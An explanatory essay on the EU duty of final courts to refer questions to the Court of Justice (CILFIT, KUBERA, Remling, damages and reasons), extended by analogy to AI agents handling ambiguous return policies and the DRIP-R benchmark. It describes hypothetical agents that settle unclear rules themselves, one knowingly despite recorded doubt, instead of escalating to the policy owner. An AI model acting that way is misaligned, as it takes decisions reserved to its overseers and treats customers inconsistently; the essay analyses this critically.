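# Accountability for wrongly deciding not to refer a question of interpretation

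## The duty to refer a question, for courts and for AI agents

A preliminary ruling is an answer that the Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, gives to a national court about the meaning of EU law or the validity of an EU act. National judges apply EU law in ordinary disputes, and they sometimes meet a provision that they can read in more than one way. A judge can then pause the case and send the Court of Justice a formal question, called a reference. After the Court answers, the national judge decides the dispute in line with that answer.

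A German dispute over a mattress shows how the work is divided between the court that refers a question and the court that answers it. As the Court of Justice of the European Union recounted in *Consumers’ right of withdrawal from online purchases applies to mattresses* (2019), Sascha Ledowski bought a mattress from the online retailer slewo, removed the protective film and then asked for his €1,094.52 back. Online buyers in the EU usually have 14 days to withdraw from a purchase. But slewo relied on an exception in the Consumer Rights Directive for sealed goods that are unsuitable for return on health or hygiene grounds once the buyer has unsealed them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether the exception covered a mattress without its film. The Court of Justice answered that it did not, because successive hotel guests sleep on the same mattress, there is a market for used mattresses,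 and a trader can clean a returned mattress much as it can clean a garment that a customer has tried on. The German court still had to decide the dispute, but the ruling bound it and any other national court facing a similar issue.

References are common and slow. The Court of Justice of the European Union registered 580 in 2025, the most in five years. Italian courts sent 110 of them and Polish courts 63. Another 65 went to the General Court, the other EU court in Luxembourg, because they fell entirely within specific areas it now handles. Proceedings of all kinds before the Court of Justice took 16.7 months on average in 2025, down from 17.7 in 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). A judge who refers a question therefore makes the parties wait, probably for more than a year.

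### Courts that may ask and courts that must

Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), any national court that needs an answer on EU law in order to give judgment "may" request one from the Court of Justice. A court of last instance, meaning one "against whose decisions there is no judicial remedy under national law", "shall" bring the matter before the Court of Justice.

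Supreme and constitutional courts are the obvious courts of last instance. *The mandate to submit a preliminary reference*, training material from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), also includes lower courts whose decisions in a particular type of proceeding cannot be challenged. It is less obvious whether a lower court counts when the loser needs permission to appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *KUBERA* (2024), which began when Slovenian customs detained cans of Red Bull that a company had shipped from Türkiye. The company lost in the Administrative Court and asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal. It also asked the Supreme Court to refer a question if it disagreed with the company's reading of the customs regulation. The Court of Justice held that the need for permission did not make the lower court a court of last instance.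 The duty to refer rested on the Supreme Court, which could not refuse permission without first considering whether it had to refer.

One reason the duty to refer falls on the last court is that no higher court can correct its mistake. When a lower court misreads EU law, a higher court can still refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The official reason, which the Court repeated in *Remling* (2026) using a formula from 1977, is that the duty exists in particular to stop a body of national case-law that conflicts with EU law from becoming established in any member state. Other courts in the country tend to follow the highest one, so its misreading also affects litigants who had no part in the original dispute. The Court observed in *KUBERA* that if a supreme court refuses leave without looking at the EU question, the lower court's reading may prevail nationally even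 though the question deserved a reference.

### The three CILFIT exceptions

Taken literally, "shall" leaves a court of last instance no choice, but the Court of Justice gave it some in *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982). Italian textile firms objected to a health inspection levy on wool from outside the Community (now the EU), relying on a Community regulation that prohibited such charges on certain animal products. The Ministry of Health replied that wool so obviously fell outside the regulation that Italy's Court of Cassation had nothing to refer. The firms answered that obviousness did not release a court of last instance from its duty to refer. The Court of Cassation referred that disagreement to the Court of Justice.

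The firms wanted a reference whenever a case required the interpretation of Community law, however clear the text seemed, and they warned that a supreme court with discretion could obstruct the integration of national and Community law. The Italian government would have required a reference for any question that was "not manifestly unfounded". For the European Commission, the EU's executive, a court could keep a question if the answer was "obvious to any lawyer with a modicum of experience", though it urged great caution. The judges accepted that courts of last instance need some discretion and confined it to three situations, the three CILFIT exceptions. Some invented variations on the mattress dispute show how each works:

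- The question is irrelevant, because no possible answer could change the outcome. Suppose a buyer tries to withdraw long after his right to do so has expired. He loses whether or not the missing film matters.
- The Court of Justice has already answered the question, which lawyers call *acte éclairé*. Suppose another online retailer refuses a mattress only because the buyer removed the film. The slewo ruling settles the point. An earlier ruling can also be enough where it resolves the same point of law in a case that is not strictly identical.
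- The answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt, which lawyers call *acte clair*. Suppose the retailer invokes the hygiene exclusion against a buyer who never broke the seal. The exclusion covers only goods that the consumer has unsealed.

The third exception is much narrower than it sounds. The Court of Justice requires the national court to be convinced that judges in Luxembourg and in the rest of the EU would find the answer just as obvious. The national court must also take into account that EU legislation exists in several equally authentic languages, that its terms may differ in meaning from the same terms in national law, and that each provision belongs to a wider context that changes over time. Later rulings adjusted the test slightly. According to EIPA, these include a 2021 judgment, *Consorzio Italian Management*, under which a court need not examine every language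 version, and a 2015 judgment that treats conflicting national decisions, together with frequent difficulties of interpretation in other member states, as a sign that the answer is not obvious.

The same training material cites a research note by the Court of Justice's documentation service, which found that national courts rarely apply the test as the Court set it out. Nils Wahl, an Advocate General (an adviser who gives the Court of Justice an independent opinion before it rules), compared the chance of meeting a true *acte clair* to that of meeting a unicorn. In a rare exception, the Dutch Supreme Court consulted other supreme courts through their network and compared language versions before it concluded that the meaning of a provision on freezing bank accounts across borders was obvious. Most courts of last instance probably rely more on their judges' own sense of certainty, which is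 hard for an outsider to check.

The duty to refer has two limits. A party cannot create it merely by asserting that the case raises a question of EU law; the court must assess that for itself. A court can also dismiss an appeal as inadmissible under its own procedural rules without reaching the EU question, provided those rules treat EU claims no worse than domestic ones and do not make EU rights practically impossible to enforce. A court that falls within an exception to the duty may still refer.

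### A refusal that nobody can appeal

If a court of last instance decides a question of interpretation itself when none of the exceptions to the duty to refer applied, that is a wrongful non-referral, even if the court's answer turns out to be right. The party who wanted a reference cannot appeal under national law, because the court is one of last instance. Nor can the party take the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court said in *CILFIT* that the reference procedure is not "a means of redress available to the parties", and confirmed in *Remling* that starting it depends entirely on the national court. Only the court that may have broken the duty could have performed it in that case, so a wrong refusal is final unless some other route exists.

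*Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on two judgments of 8 September 2026, describes the claim of employees whom the airline Air Atlantis dismissed in 1993. Portugal's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2009 and declined to refer the question to the Court of Justice, which held in 2015 that it should have referred it. The employees were still seeking compensation from the Portuguese state in September 2026, when the Court of Justice sent the matter back to the national judges for a final assessment.

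Their action for damages is one of four routes by which somebody can hold a court of last instance, or its state, to account.

| Route | Who starts it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons | Nobody has to: the duty arises once a party relies on EU law, even without a request for a reference | A written explanation of why one of the three CILFIT exceptions applies |
| Review for arbitrariness | The disappointed party, before the European Court of Human Rights or, in some countries, a constitutional court | A finding that the refusal violated the right to a fair hearing or a similar constitutional right |
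| Damages from the state | The person harmed, by suing the state in the national courts | Compensation, if the claim meets the conditions of EU law |
| Infringement action | The European Commission, against the member state | A judgment that the state breached EU law, and a financial penalty if the state fails to correct the breach |

None of these routes is equivalent to an appeal. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, looks for arbitrariness. According to its registry's *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal*, the judges check whether the national court gave proper reasons and disregard any mistakes it made in interpreting the law. EIPA notes that constitutional courts in Germany, Austria and Spain can treat a failure to refer as a violation of a right under the national constitution. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in September 2026 that a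 failure to refer is not enough for damages, and that the national court must also have breached another rule of EU law meant to give rights to individuals. The Commission decides whether to bring an infringement action, and the person who lost the case cannot force it to do so.

A damages claim can, however, still bring the original question before the Court of Justice. The Air Atlantis employees got their answer this way in 2015, after the Lisbon court hearing their claim against the state made the reference that the Supreme Court had refused to make in 2009.

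### The same choice for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with little or no human involvement at each step. A company might use one to read customers' messages, look up their orders, and grant or refuse refunds. The agent applies the company's written rules, and each rule has, or should have, a policy owner, the person or body with authority to settle its meaning. When a rule's wording is unclear, the agent can choose a reading and act on it, or it can escalate, meaning pass the question to the policy owner or another authorized human.

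In this invented example, a clothing retailer has an AI agent that handles returns. For purchases in its shops, the retailer voluntarily offers a refund within 30 days if the goods are "in unused condition". A customer buys a jacket in one of the shops, tries it on once at home and finds it too tight. A week later, she asks the agent for a refund and tells it that she has tried the jacket on. The jacket is undamaged. No written guidance explains what "unused" means, and the policy owner, the retailer's head of returns, has never considered the point.

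The agent can plausibly read "unused" in two ways. A jacket may be unused until somebody wears it for its ordinary purpose, in which case trying it on for size does not count and the customer gets a refund. Or it may stop being unused as soon as the buyer puts it on, in which case she gets nothing. It matters that she bought the jacket in a shop, because a retailer selling it to her online in the EU could not have relied on its own wording alone. The Consumer Rights Directive expressly allows online buyers to return garments after trying them on, as the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in the mattress case.

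The three CILFIT exceptions carry over fairly easily to this setting. If the customer had come back after 45 days, the meaning of "unused" would be irrelevant. If the head of returns had already written that trying an item on is fine, the agent could follow that answer. If the customer had worn the jacket on a week's hike and returned it muddy, no sensible reader of the rule would think it was "unused". None of the three applies on these facts, so an agent under a duty modelled on Article 267 should escalate. If it decides by itself, it has missed an escalation, even if the head of returns would have chosen the same reading.

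The duty also serves the same purpose for agents as for courts. One jacket matters little to a large retailer, but the agent may apply the same words to thousands of returns. If it always reads them strictly, that reading becomes the retailer's practice without anybody in authority having chosen it. If its reading varies between conversations, customers with identical jackets get different treatment. For courts, Article 267 addresses the equivalent problems of national case-law that departs from EU law and decisions that diverge between countries.

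The comparison has limits. A treaty binds the courts, whereas an agent has a duty to escalate only so far as the company, or a law that applies to the company, creates one. The retailer can overrule its agent at any time, and the customer can complain to a member of staff or perhaps go to court, so the agent's refusal is not legally final. Asking is also much quicker for an agent, since the head of returns might reply within the hour, although an agent that referred every return would save the retailer very little work.

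In practice the refusal may still be final, since few people will pursue a dispute over one jacket. Suppose the agent picks the strict reading and replies that the jacket does not meet the returns conditions. The customer cannot tell that another reading was available, and the head of returns never hears of the case.

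## Wrong answers and wrongful failures to refer

Suppose that a month later a shop assistant mentions the refused jacket to the head of returns, who decides that trying a garment on at home does not count as using it. The agent then made an error of substance, because it misread the rule, and an error of procedure, because it answered a question that somebody else should have decided. The two errors often occur together, but either can occur alone.

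EU law treats a wrong answer and a wrongful failure to refer as separate breaches. *Commission v France* (2018), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a French tax on dividends that parent companies passed on to their shareholders. A parent company received a credit to set against the tax when the dividends came from a French subsidiary, but not when they came from a foreign one. In 2011, on a reference from France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, the Court of Justice had found this difference unlawful. The Conseil d'État then had to work out how much two companies could reclaim. In December 2012 it refused to count tax that a foreign subsidiary's own subsidiary had paid, without making a second reference. In 2018 the Court of Justice declared that France had broken the Treaty's rules on establishment and capital by refusing to count that tax,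 and separately that France had broken Article 267 because the Conseil d'État had not made a reference.

### Four combinations

An agent may or may not have had a duty to escalate, and its answer may have been right or wrong. "Right" here means matching the answer that the policy owner eventually gives, or plainly would give if she considered the point.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
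| No duty to escalate | A customer returns the jacket muddy after a week's hike, and the agent refuses a refund. No error. | The agent refunds the muddy jacket. Error of substance. |
| Duty to escalate | A customer has tried the jacket on at home. The agent pays the refund, and the head of returns later agrees. Error of procedure. | The agent refuses the refund, and the head of returns later decides that trying on is fine. Both errors. |

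Refunding the muddy jacket is an ordinary mistake about a clear rule. The agent makes a similar mistake if it overlooks a note in which the head of returns has already said that customers may try things on. It had nothing to ask her, and the company should make sure the agent finds and reads the guidance. The case is different if the agent has read the note and thinks it mistaken. Michal Bobek, an Advocate General, wrote in a 2021 Opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union that a court of last instance must refer if it wishes to depart from an earlier ruling, and must explain its disagreement. By the same logic, the agent should escalate.

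The hardest case to assess is an agent that should have asked but guessed, and was right. The Court of Justice's reasoning suggests that this is still a failure, even though the customer has her money and the head of returns is content. The Court said that the Conseil d'État had to refer "in order to avert the risk of an incorrect interpretation", and that risk exists when a court decides without referring, even if its answer turns out to be right. The Court did not need to address a lucky guess, because the Conseil d'État had got the answer wrong.

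There is also a practical reason to count wrongful failures to refer, and not only wrong answers. Suppose an agent meets 100 rules, each with two plausible readings, and picks between them at random. It will be right about 50 times. A company that counts only wrong answers will find about 50 failures, although the agent should have referred all 100 questions. The company will also learn nothing from the lucky guesses, even though the agent is likely to be wrong about half the time on the next 100 rules. A lucky guess may cause no financial loss, which makes it a poor basis for a damages claim, but it is still a reason to correct the agent.

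### Four ways of not asking

A missed escalation looks much the same from outside however it came about, but the conduct behind it can differ a great deal.

The agent may never notice the question because it assumes, as most people reading the rule quickly would, that "unused" has a single meaning. Courts also miss questions this way, and Bobek thought it unrealistic to expect judges to look for interpretative problems that nobody has raised. His view makes sense in a courtroom, where each side has a lawyer with every incentive to point out a second reading. It applies poorly to a returns desk, where a customer with a tight jacket is unlikely to argue that "unused" is ambiguous, so if the agent does not notice, probably nobody will.

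Or the agent may notice the question but misjudge how clear the rule is. It considers whether trying on counts as use, decides that it obviously does, and refuses. The Conseil d'État's decision fits this pattern, at least on the French government's account, which was that the answers could be clearly inferred from existing case-law.

It is more serious when an agent sees real doubt but decides the question without referring it. It might write in its working notes that the policy does not define "unused", that both readings are reasonable, and that it will refuse because a refusal is easier to reverse. Courts seldom leave such evidence, since a court that admitted reasonable doubt in its judgment would come close to admitting a breach of its duty to refer. An AI agent's written reasoning could provide this evidence if the company keeps it.

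Finally, a refusal to refer is not wrongful merely because a party requested a reference. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2014) considered a complaint from an applicant who had argued that only a reference could settle whether a German provision violated EU law. The Higher Regional Court had dismissed the appeal as manifestly unfounded, and the constitutional complaint also failed. In 2022, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected another complaint, this time about a question on the copyright directive that the Federal Court of Justice had not referred. The complainant had not shown that the Federal Court of Justice handled its duty to refer in an "untenable" manner.

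Once a customer writes, "Could you check with someone whether trying it on counts?", the agent can't later say it was unaware of the question, though it might still sincerely find the answer clear or go ahead despite doubts. Bobek wrote that judges may not sweep problems "under the carpet" once the parties have raised them, but some still do. He cited *Dhahbi v. Italy*, in which Italy's Court of Cassation did not mention the applicant's request for a referral, so readers of the judgment could not tell whether the judges had considered it.

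These differences affect how severely a company should treat a missed escalation, which is a matter for the fault standard. Whether the agent missed one depends on how doubtful the question was, not on these differences.

### What the decision-maker could have known

Doubt can mean the judge's own uncertainty, or a disagreement that any well-informed reader would have found in the material. Bobek complained that the Court of Justice had wavered between the two. In *X and van Dijk*, the Dutch Supreme Court asked whether it could decide a question alone even though a lower Dutch court had referred the same one. The Court of Justice said it could, because courts of last instance must take responsibility for judging whether an answer is obvious. In the Air Atlantis case, by contrast, the Court of Justice relied on the disagreement among other courts to hold that the Portuguese Supreme Court should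 have referred the question.

Making the duty to refer depend on private doubt favours overconfident agents, because an agent that never notices a second reading has no doubt and so would have no duty. Bobek proposed moving from "I do not know" to "these are the alternatives I have to choose from". Under his proposal, a court of last instance would have a strict duty to refer once somebody had put two or more plausible readings before it.

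When the Court of Justice decided *Consorzio Italian Management*, the case in which he gave that Opinion, it kept much of the older language, including the requirement that the national court "be convinced". A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union repeats that requirement. It tests the judge's conviction about how other judges would see the question.

Bobek's version is probably easier to apply to an agent. An auditor can check whether the returns policy, the customer's messages and any guidance that existed on the day supported a second reading.

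The auditor should ignore anything that happened after the agent made its decision. If the head of returns rules in January that trying on is fine, the agent could not have read her ruling in December, and she may have based it on complaints that arrived over Christmas. Since she had never considered the point before, there was arguably no answer in December for the agent to get wrong, only a choice that was hers to make. Her ruling will also make the generous reading look obvious in hindsight, so an agent that happened to pick it will look sensible, although it knew no more than an agent that picked the strict one.

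A later ruling settles whether there was an error of substance. It is weaker evidence of an error of procedure, though the Court of Justice relied on it in *Commission v France*. The Court held that, because the Conseil d'État's reading differed from its own, reasonable doubt "could not be ruled out" in 2012. This argument has some force. If a country's highest administrative court and the Court of Justice read the same provisions differently, each after hearing full argument, the provisions were probably open to both readings. But a difference can also mean that one court misread a clear text, as the agent did when it refunded the muddy jacket. And a later ruling that agrees with the national court does not prove the question was easy, because the national court may have guessed well. Turmo (2019), in *A Dialogue of Unequals*, found "somewhat circular reasoning" in the European Commission's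 version of the argument.

Better evidence was already available in 2012. Just 27 days before the French decision, the Court of Justice had ruled in a British case, *Test Claimants*, on how states must treat tax paid by indirect subsidiaries. The Conseil d'État knew about that ruling, but Turmo recounts that its *rapporteur public*, a member of the court who advises the judges on how to decide, argued that the British system worked on a different logic, and the judges agreed. The Court of Justice later held that they "could not be certain" its own judges would find this distinction equally obvious. Anybody could have made that assessment in December 2012 without knowing how the Court would rule six years later. Bobek criticized the judgment for not working through the detailed CILFIT criteria but accepted that there had been reasonable doubt.

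### Why there is no answer key

Engineers often test an AI agent by comparing its decisions with a list of correct ones. This works for the muddy jacket, but there is no correct decision to list for the jacket that the customer only tried on until the head of returns has chosen a reading.

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard test for AI systems, made up entirely of cases that have no single correct answer. The researchers, from an Austrian university and Amazon, started with Amazon's return policy, which requires items to be "in unused condition" without defining the phrase. A language model searched the policy for ambiguities, and two human experts checked the results. Another model then wrote return requests whose outcome depended on at least one of these ambiguities. In one request, a customer who has been warned for "abuse of the return service"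 wants to send back headphones after two hours of testing, a wall charger after a single use, and an unopened laptop cover.

The final set has 40 such tasks. The researchers combined each with 10 customer personas to make 400 scenarios, and had a language model play the customer. Four other models took turns as the agent: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A conversation could end in a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a denial, a replacement, escalation to a human, or the customer giving up. Across the four models, 34% of conversations ended in a full refund, 18% in a denial and 16% in escalation.

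All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% they reached four different ones. The models were also inconsistent with themselves. The researchers ran each one three times on a sample of 98 scenarios and compared the runs in pairs:

| Model | Pairs of runs with the same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% |

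With three of the four models, a customer who made the same request twice would get different results more than half the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed in 21.1% of the sample, close to the roughly 20% expected if two outcomes were drawn at random from the overall mix.

Borkakoty and colleagues gave human experts 10 of the tasks and the policy, without any model's output, and asked them to tick every outcome that a customer service agent might plausibly apply. Each task drew between three and five plausible outcomes, and the experts differed over at least one of them in nine of the 10 tasks, so their responses did not provide the missing answer key. Because they were listing defensible outcomes rather than deciding returns, the exercise does not measure how often human staff would disagree in practice. It does suggest that people can establish that a case has several defensible answers more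 easily than they can say which answers those are. If so, an auditor will often find it easier to prove a wrongful failure to refer than a wrong answer.

Some of the variation has little to do with what the policy means. Amazon allows a refund, a replacement or an exchange for most products, so two agents can read "unused" the same way and still reach different outcomes. The simulated customer's messages also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the exercise with airline bookings and a policy based on Ryanair's, GPT-5's outcome varied in 46 of 100 scenarios, but in only 23 once they merged labels that meant nearly the same thing. All four models also denied refunds more often under the same policy when instructed to be direct than when instructed to be very helpful.

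The 16% escalation figure pools the four models, which may have differed widely. The other 84% is not a rate of missed escalations, because the benchmark treats escalation as one of several defensible outcomes. Under a duty modelled on Article 267, however, most of these scenarios would probably have called for escalation, since every task depends on an ambiguous clause that affects the result. Other benchmarks measure more directly how often agents ask when they should.

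In a further experiment, on 80 scenarios, the researchers gave the agents a version of the policy with the ambiguities resolved, which is roughly what a policy owner's answer would provide. A separate model scored the agents' adherence to the policy on a five-point scale, and the average score rose by 0.26. The experiment measured the quality of the agents' conduct, not whether the four models agreed with one another more often.

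DRIP-R is small and rests mainly on one company's policy, and none of its four agents is among the strongest models of late 2026. Its tasks are also unrepresentative by design. The researchers chose them from a shortlist of 60, keeping the 35 on which a model had given varying answers in a trial and only five of the others. The 4.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary returns, most of which are presumably much easier. Newer models may well be more consistent, but an agent that decides a question it should have referred commits the error of procedure however consistently it answers.

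## The duty to explain a refusal to refer in EU law

When a court of last instance decides a question of EU law without referring it to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the parties can judge that decision only by what the court has written. If the judges wrote nothing about a reference, nobody outside the court can tell whether they relied on one of the three CILFIT exceptions, had some other reason, or never considered a reference. In 2021 the Court of Justice required such courts to explain a refusal to refer, and in March 2026 it set out how full the explanation must be.

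### From *Consorzio* to *KUBERA*

Under paragraph 51 of *Consorzio Italian Management*, the 2021 judgment that followed Bobek's Opinion, a court of last instance that considers itself free not to refer must show in its reasons which of the three CILFIT exceptions it relies on. Those exceptions do not include a heavy caseload or the view that a case matters only to its parties.

Some national procedures for disposing of appeals quickly did not provide for such an explanation. One was at issue in *KUBERA*, the Slovenian case about the cans of Red Bull. In *Voor- en nadelen van het beperken van het bestuursrechtelijke hoger beroep*, a study for the Dutch housing ministry, Tolsma, de Graaf and colleagues (2025) explain that Slovenian law let the Supreme Court refuse permission to appeal by stating that the appellant had not met the statutory conditions, without giving substantive reasons. The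 Court of Justice held in October 2024 that, once a party had raised a question of EU law, a refusal that ended the case had to explain why the Supreme Court had no duty to refer, although the amount of explanation could vary from case to case.

*KUBERA* dealt with permission to appeal. The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, instead examined immigration appeals in full and then dismissed most of them in a few standard sentences.

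### The Dutch residence permit case

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-767/23 [Remling]* (2026) arose from an application for a Dutch residence permit by A.M., a Moroccan national whose wife and children are Dutch and live in the Netherlands. (The Court invented the name *Remling* for the case.) The Dutch authorities refused the application in October 2019 because he already had a residence permit in Spain.

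A.M. relied on Article 20 TFEU, the Treaty provision on EU citizenship, which can entitle a parent from outside the EU to live with a child who is an EU citizen. The Court of Justice had interpreted that right in *Chavez-Vilchez* (2017). The District Court of The Hague read *Chavez-Vilchez* as requiring A.M. to prove that his children had no residence permit in Spain and could not get one, and it dismissed his claim in March 2021. On appeal, A.M. argued that the District Court had misread *Chavez-Vilchez*. He also argued that it should have made a reference, because Dutch courts disagreed about who had to prove what. He asked the Council of State to make one.

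Because the Council of State thought the Court of Justice's case-law already answered the question, it could have dismissed the appeal with its usual text: the appeal did not lead it to set aside the judgment, no further reasons were needed, and the notice of appeal contained no question that needed an answer in the interests of the uniformity or development of the law or of judicial protection in general. A.M. could not have learned from that text how the Council of State had assessed his argument about Spain, or whether it had considered a reference.

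Article 91(2) of the Dutch Law on foreign nationals permits this. Marseille, Wever and Bex-Reimert (2021), in *Het motiveren van uitspraken in het hoger beroep in het vreemdelingenrecht*, trace the provision to a fear of too many appeals. When the Netherlands introduced appeals in immigration cases, the legislature expected about 13,000 a year. According to Tolsma and colleagues, the number rose from 643 in 2001 to 7,600 in 2010 and has stayed around that level since. The Council of State nevertheless used Article 91(2) in about 90% of its immigration rulings between 2012 and 2016. In 2015 it held that it could also reject a request for a reference this way. *Consorzio* cast doubt on that position, and in December 2023 the Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether it could continue to do so.

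The Council of State's main argument was its workload. Its immigration chamber gave 11,047 judgments on the merits from 2020 to 2023, 85% of them with only summary reasoning. Many appellants asked for a reference, some without saying why, and answering each request in terms of the CILFIT exceptions would take time. The Council added that the District Court had already heard each case and given full reasons, and that the Council itself always examined the appeal fully, even if its ruling did not show this.

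On 24 March 2026 a Grand Chamber of 13 judges rejected the argument. A member state may let its highest court use summary reasoning to save time for more important cases. But even summary reasoning must "set out, specifically and concretely, the reasons why" one of the three CILFIT exceptions applies. It is not enough for the court to record only that the case meets the national conditions for summary dismissal.

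### How much a court has to write

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not ask for the same amount of reasoning in every case. The mattress dispute can again supply invented examples:

| Ground for keeping the question | Reasons required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question is irrelevant | Usually brief | The buyer withdrew after the deadline, so he loses whatever the hygiene exclusion means. |
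| The Court of Justice has answered a materially identical question | A citation may be enough | A retailer refuses a mattress because the buyer removed the film. The court cites the slewo ruling. |
| Established case-law resolves the point, but the issues are not strictly identical | Possibly fuller | A retailer refuses a pillow because the buyer removed the film. The court explains why what the slewo ruling said about cleaning and resale also holds for pillows. |
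| The answer is obvious | Usually fuller | The buyer never broke the seal. The court explains why an exclusion for unsealed goods cannot apply, and why courts elsewhere would see no doubt either. |

The harder a court's reason for not referring is for an outsider to check, the longer its explanation generally has to be. If the court relies on an earlier ruling, anyone can look it up and compare the two questions. But a claim that the answer is obvious rests on the judges' own conviction, so readers need to know what convinced them.

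A court that declines to refer a question because the answer is obvious must therefore explain in writing why it is convinced that other courts of last instance and the Court of Justice would also have no doubt. Merely stating that the provision is clear is not enough. The court does not have to show in detail that the others would interpret the provision the same way, since that might require a judge to research the case-law of every other member state before deciding a simple question without a reference.

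In A.M.'s case, the Council of State believed that existing case-law settled the matter. Merely citing *Chavez-Vilchez* might not have been enough, since A.M. had pointed out that Dutch courts drew different conclusions from it about the burden of proof. The Council of State would presumably have had to identify the passage that settled the burden of proof and explain why the disagreement did not matter.

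*The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)*, a commentary on the Italian legal site Eurojus, criticizes the Court for not specifying how much detail "specific and concrete" requires. The criticism is only partly fair, because the Court did rank the exceptions by how much explanation each needs. But it gave no example of an adequate paragraph, and its phrase "as a general rule" leaves room for argument. The same commentary considers the Opinion of Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta more demanding than the judgment. In her view, a national court must not only name the exception it relies on but also enable the parties to understand why it thought the exception applied. The judgment requires something close to this, since it also asks the court to explain why the exception applies.

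### When the duty applies

A party's reliance on EU law is enough to trigger the duty, whereas the European Court of Human Rights expects reasons only when someone has asked for a reference. The Court of Justice reasoned that because a national court can make a reference without a request from the parties, its duty to explain a refusal cannot depend on a request either.

The duty also applies when neither party mentions EU law but the national court has the power or the obligation to raise a binding rule of EU law itself. This part of the duty will be hard to enforce, because if the parties overlook a point of EU law and the judges do not mention it, probably nobody will notice that an explanation is missing.

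A court of last instance may adopt the reasons of the court below, but only if it says so expressly and the lower court explained why one of the exceptions applied. Both conditions matter in the Netherlands. The Council of State said in 2019 that a summary dismissal did not imply agreement with the District Court's reasoning, so a reader could not assume that it had adopted that reasoning. It also told the Court of Justice that it might summarily dismiss an appeal where the District Court had rejected a request for a reference without proper reasons, or had not examined the request, and in those cases there are no adequate reasons to adopt. Lower courts usually have no duty to refer, so they have little reason to explain a refusal in terms of the CILFIT exceptions.

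The title of the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on *Remling*, *A national court or tribunal of last instance must always give reasons* (2026), is slightly overstated. A court that rejects an appeal as inadmissible under its own procedural rules, for example because it arrived late, need not give reasons based on the CILFIT exceptions, provided the rules meet the conditions described earlier. The Council of State asked whether the same could apply to admissible appeals that it dismissed summarily, but the Court of Justice declined to extend the exception to them. Judges who summarily dismiss an admissible appeal have answered the question of EU law, at least by implication, whereas judges who reject an appeal as inadmissible never reach it.

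### Whether written reasons prevent wrongful refusals

The argument for requiring reasons is that a judge who must write down which exception to the duty to refer applies has to check whether one does. The parties can then see the result, and someone outside the court can review it. If all this holds, courts of last instance should wrongly refuse to refer questions less often.

The Council of State's practice casts some doubt on the claim about checking, because its staff were already checking. Marseille and colleagues describe the detailed internal notes that legal staff wrote on the appeals. One respondent wondered who on earth the careful scrutiny of these notes was for, if only the judge and the staff lawyer would ever read them. Writing a public version of the same analysis might therefore not have made anyone think harder.

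But the staff may have been checking for something else. Under Article 91(2), the Council of State considered whether an appeal could succeed and whether it raised an issue of general importance. It told the Court of Justice that an appeal that did neither generally contained no question to refer. That does not always follow. As Marseille and colleagues recount, the legal scholar Marcelle Reneman pointed to cases in which the Council of State held back so that the district courts could first develop their own case-law on a point. If such a point is one of EU law, relevant to the outcome and still open, none of the CILFIT exceptions applies. A judge who had to name an exception would probably notice this. But a judge can also decide first and look for a suitable exception afterwards, and readers cannot tell from the finished text whether that happened.

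The benefit to the parties is easier to defend. Reneman objected that an appellant who receives the standard text cannot tell whether the judges assessed the request for a reference, and a specific reason answers that objection. A.M.'s lawyer, Ellen Gelok, called the judgment "a wonderful ruling" in Courthouse News' *EU court raises the bar for avoiding referrals*. However, the duty does not give the parties a right to a reference. The Eurojus commentary notes that the Court presents the duty mainly as necessary for the reference system to work, and only secondarily as a protection for litigants.

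Review is the weakest step, since no higher national court can hear an ordinary appeal. Only a constitutional court, the European Court of Human Rights, a judge hearing a claim for damages, or the European Commission might review the refusal afterwards. Giving reasons does not make review available where national law provides none, but it helps all of these reviewers. If a court claims that the Court of Justice has already answered the question, a reviewer can check the cited ruling. Without reasons, the reviewer must first guess which exception the court had in mind.

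The Eurojus commentary predicts that *Remling* will lead to better-explained refusals more than to references. This seems plausible for judges who are already sure of their answer. Even so, a wrong refusal does less harm when the court gives reasons, because a later litigant can show where the reasoning fails and another court can refer the question.

### The cost of giving reasons

The roughly 9,400 summary dismissals over four years average about 2,350 a year. If writing a specific reason for each took 15 minutes, this would add just under 600 hours of work a year, about a third of one full-time job. If it took an hour, it would add nearly one and a half jobs. These times are guesses, and the totals are on the high side because not every appellant relies on EU law. For comparison, when Marseille and colleagues surveyed the staff handling immigration cases at the Council of State, they approached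 17 judges and 72 legal staff.

In 2020, the Council of State began a pilot in which it added a short reason to some of its summary dismissals. The pilot covered dismissals in general and was not designed for refusals to refer. The average immigration case took 15 weeks in 2020, the same as in 2019. This is limited evidence that giving reasons does not slow cases down, because the number of cases fell from 8,788 to 6,003, so staff had more time for each one.

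Of the judges and legal staff who responded, a little over 40% wanted to wind the pilot down and 30% wanted to expand it. More than half of the judges favoured expansion, while nearly half of the legal staff, who draft the internal notes, wanted the pilot to shrink. Some of the staff's complaints were about the procedure rather than the writing. Before choosing a stock reason, they had to work through every category in the internal note. They could cite only one earlier ruling, so if an answer depended on two, the appellant got no reason. One staff lawyer said adding a short explanation did not take too long.

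Dismissing appeals without explanation also has drawbacks. Ashley Terlouw, another critic whom Marseille and colleagues discuss, argued that lawyers who do not know why an appeal failed may bring a similar one with slightly different emphasis. Marseille and colleagues also thought that the Council of State could reuse its internal notes in writing public reasons, and concluded that it could feasibly make unexplained dismissals the exception.

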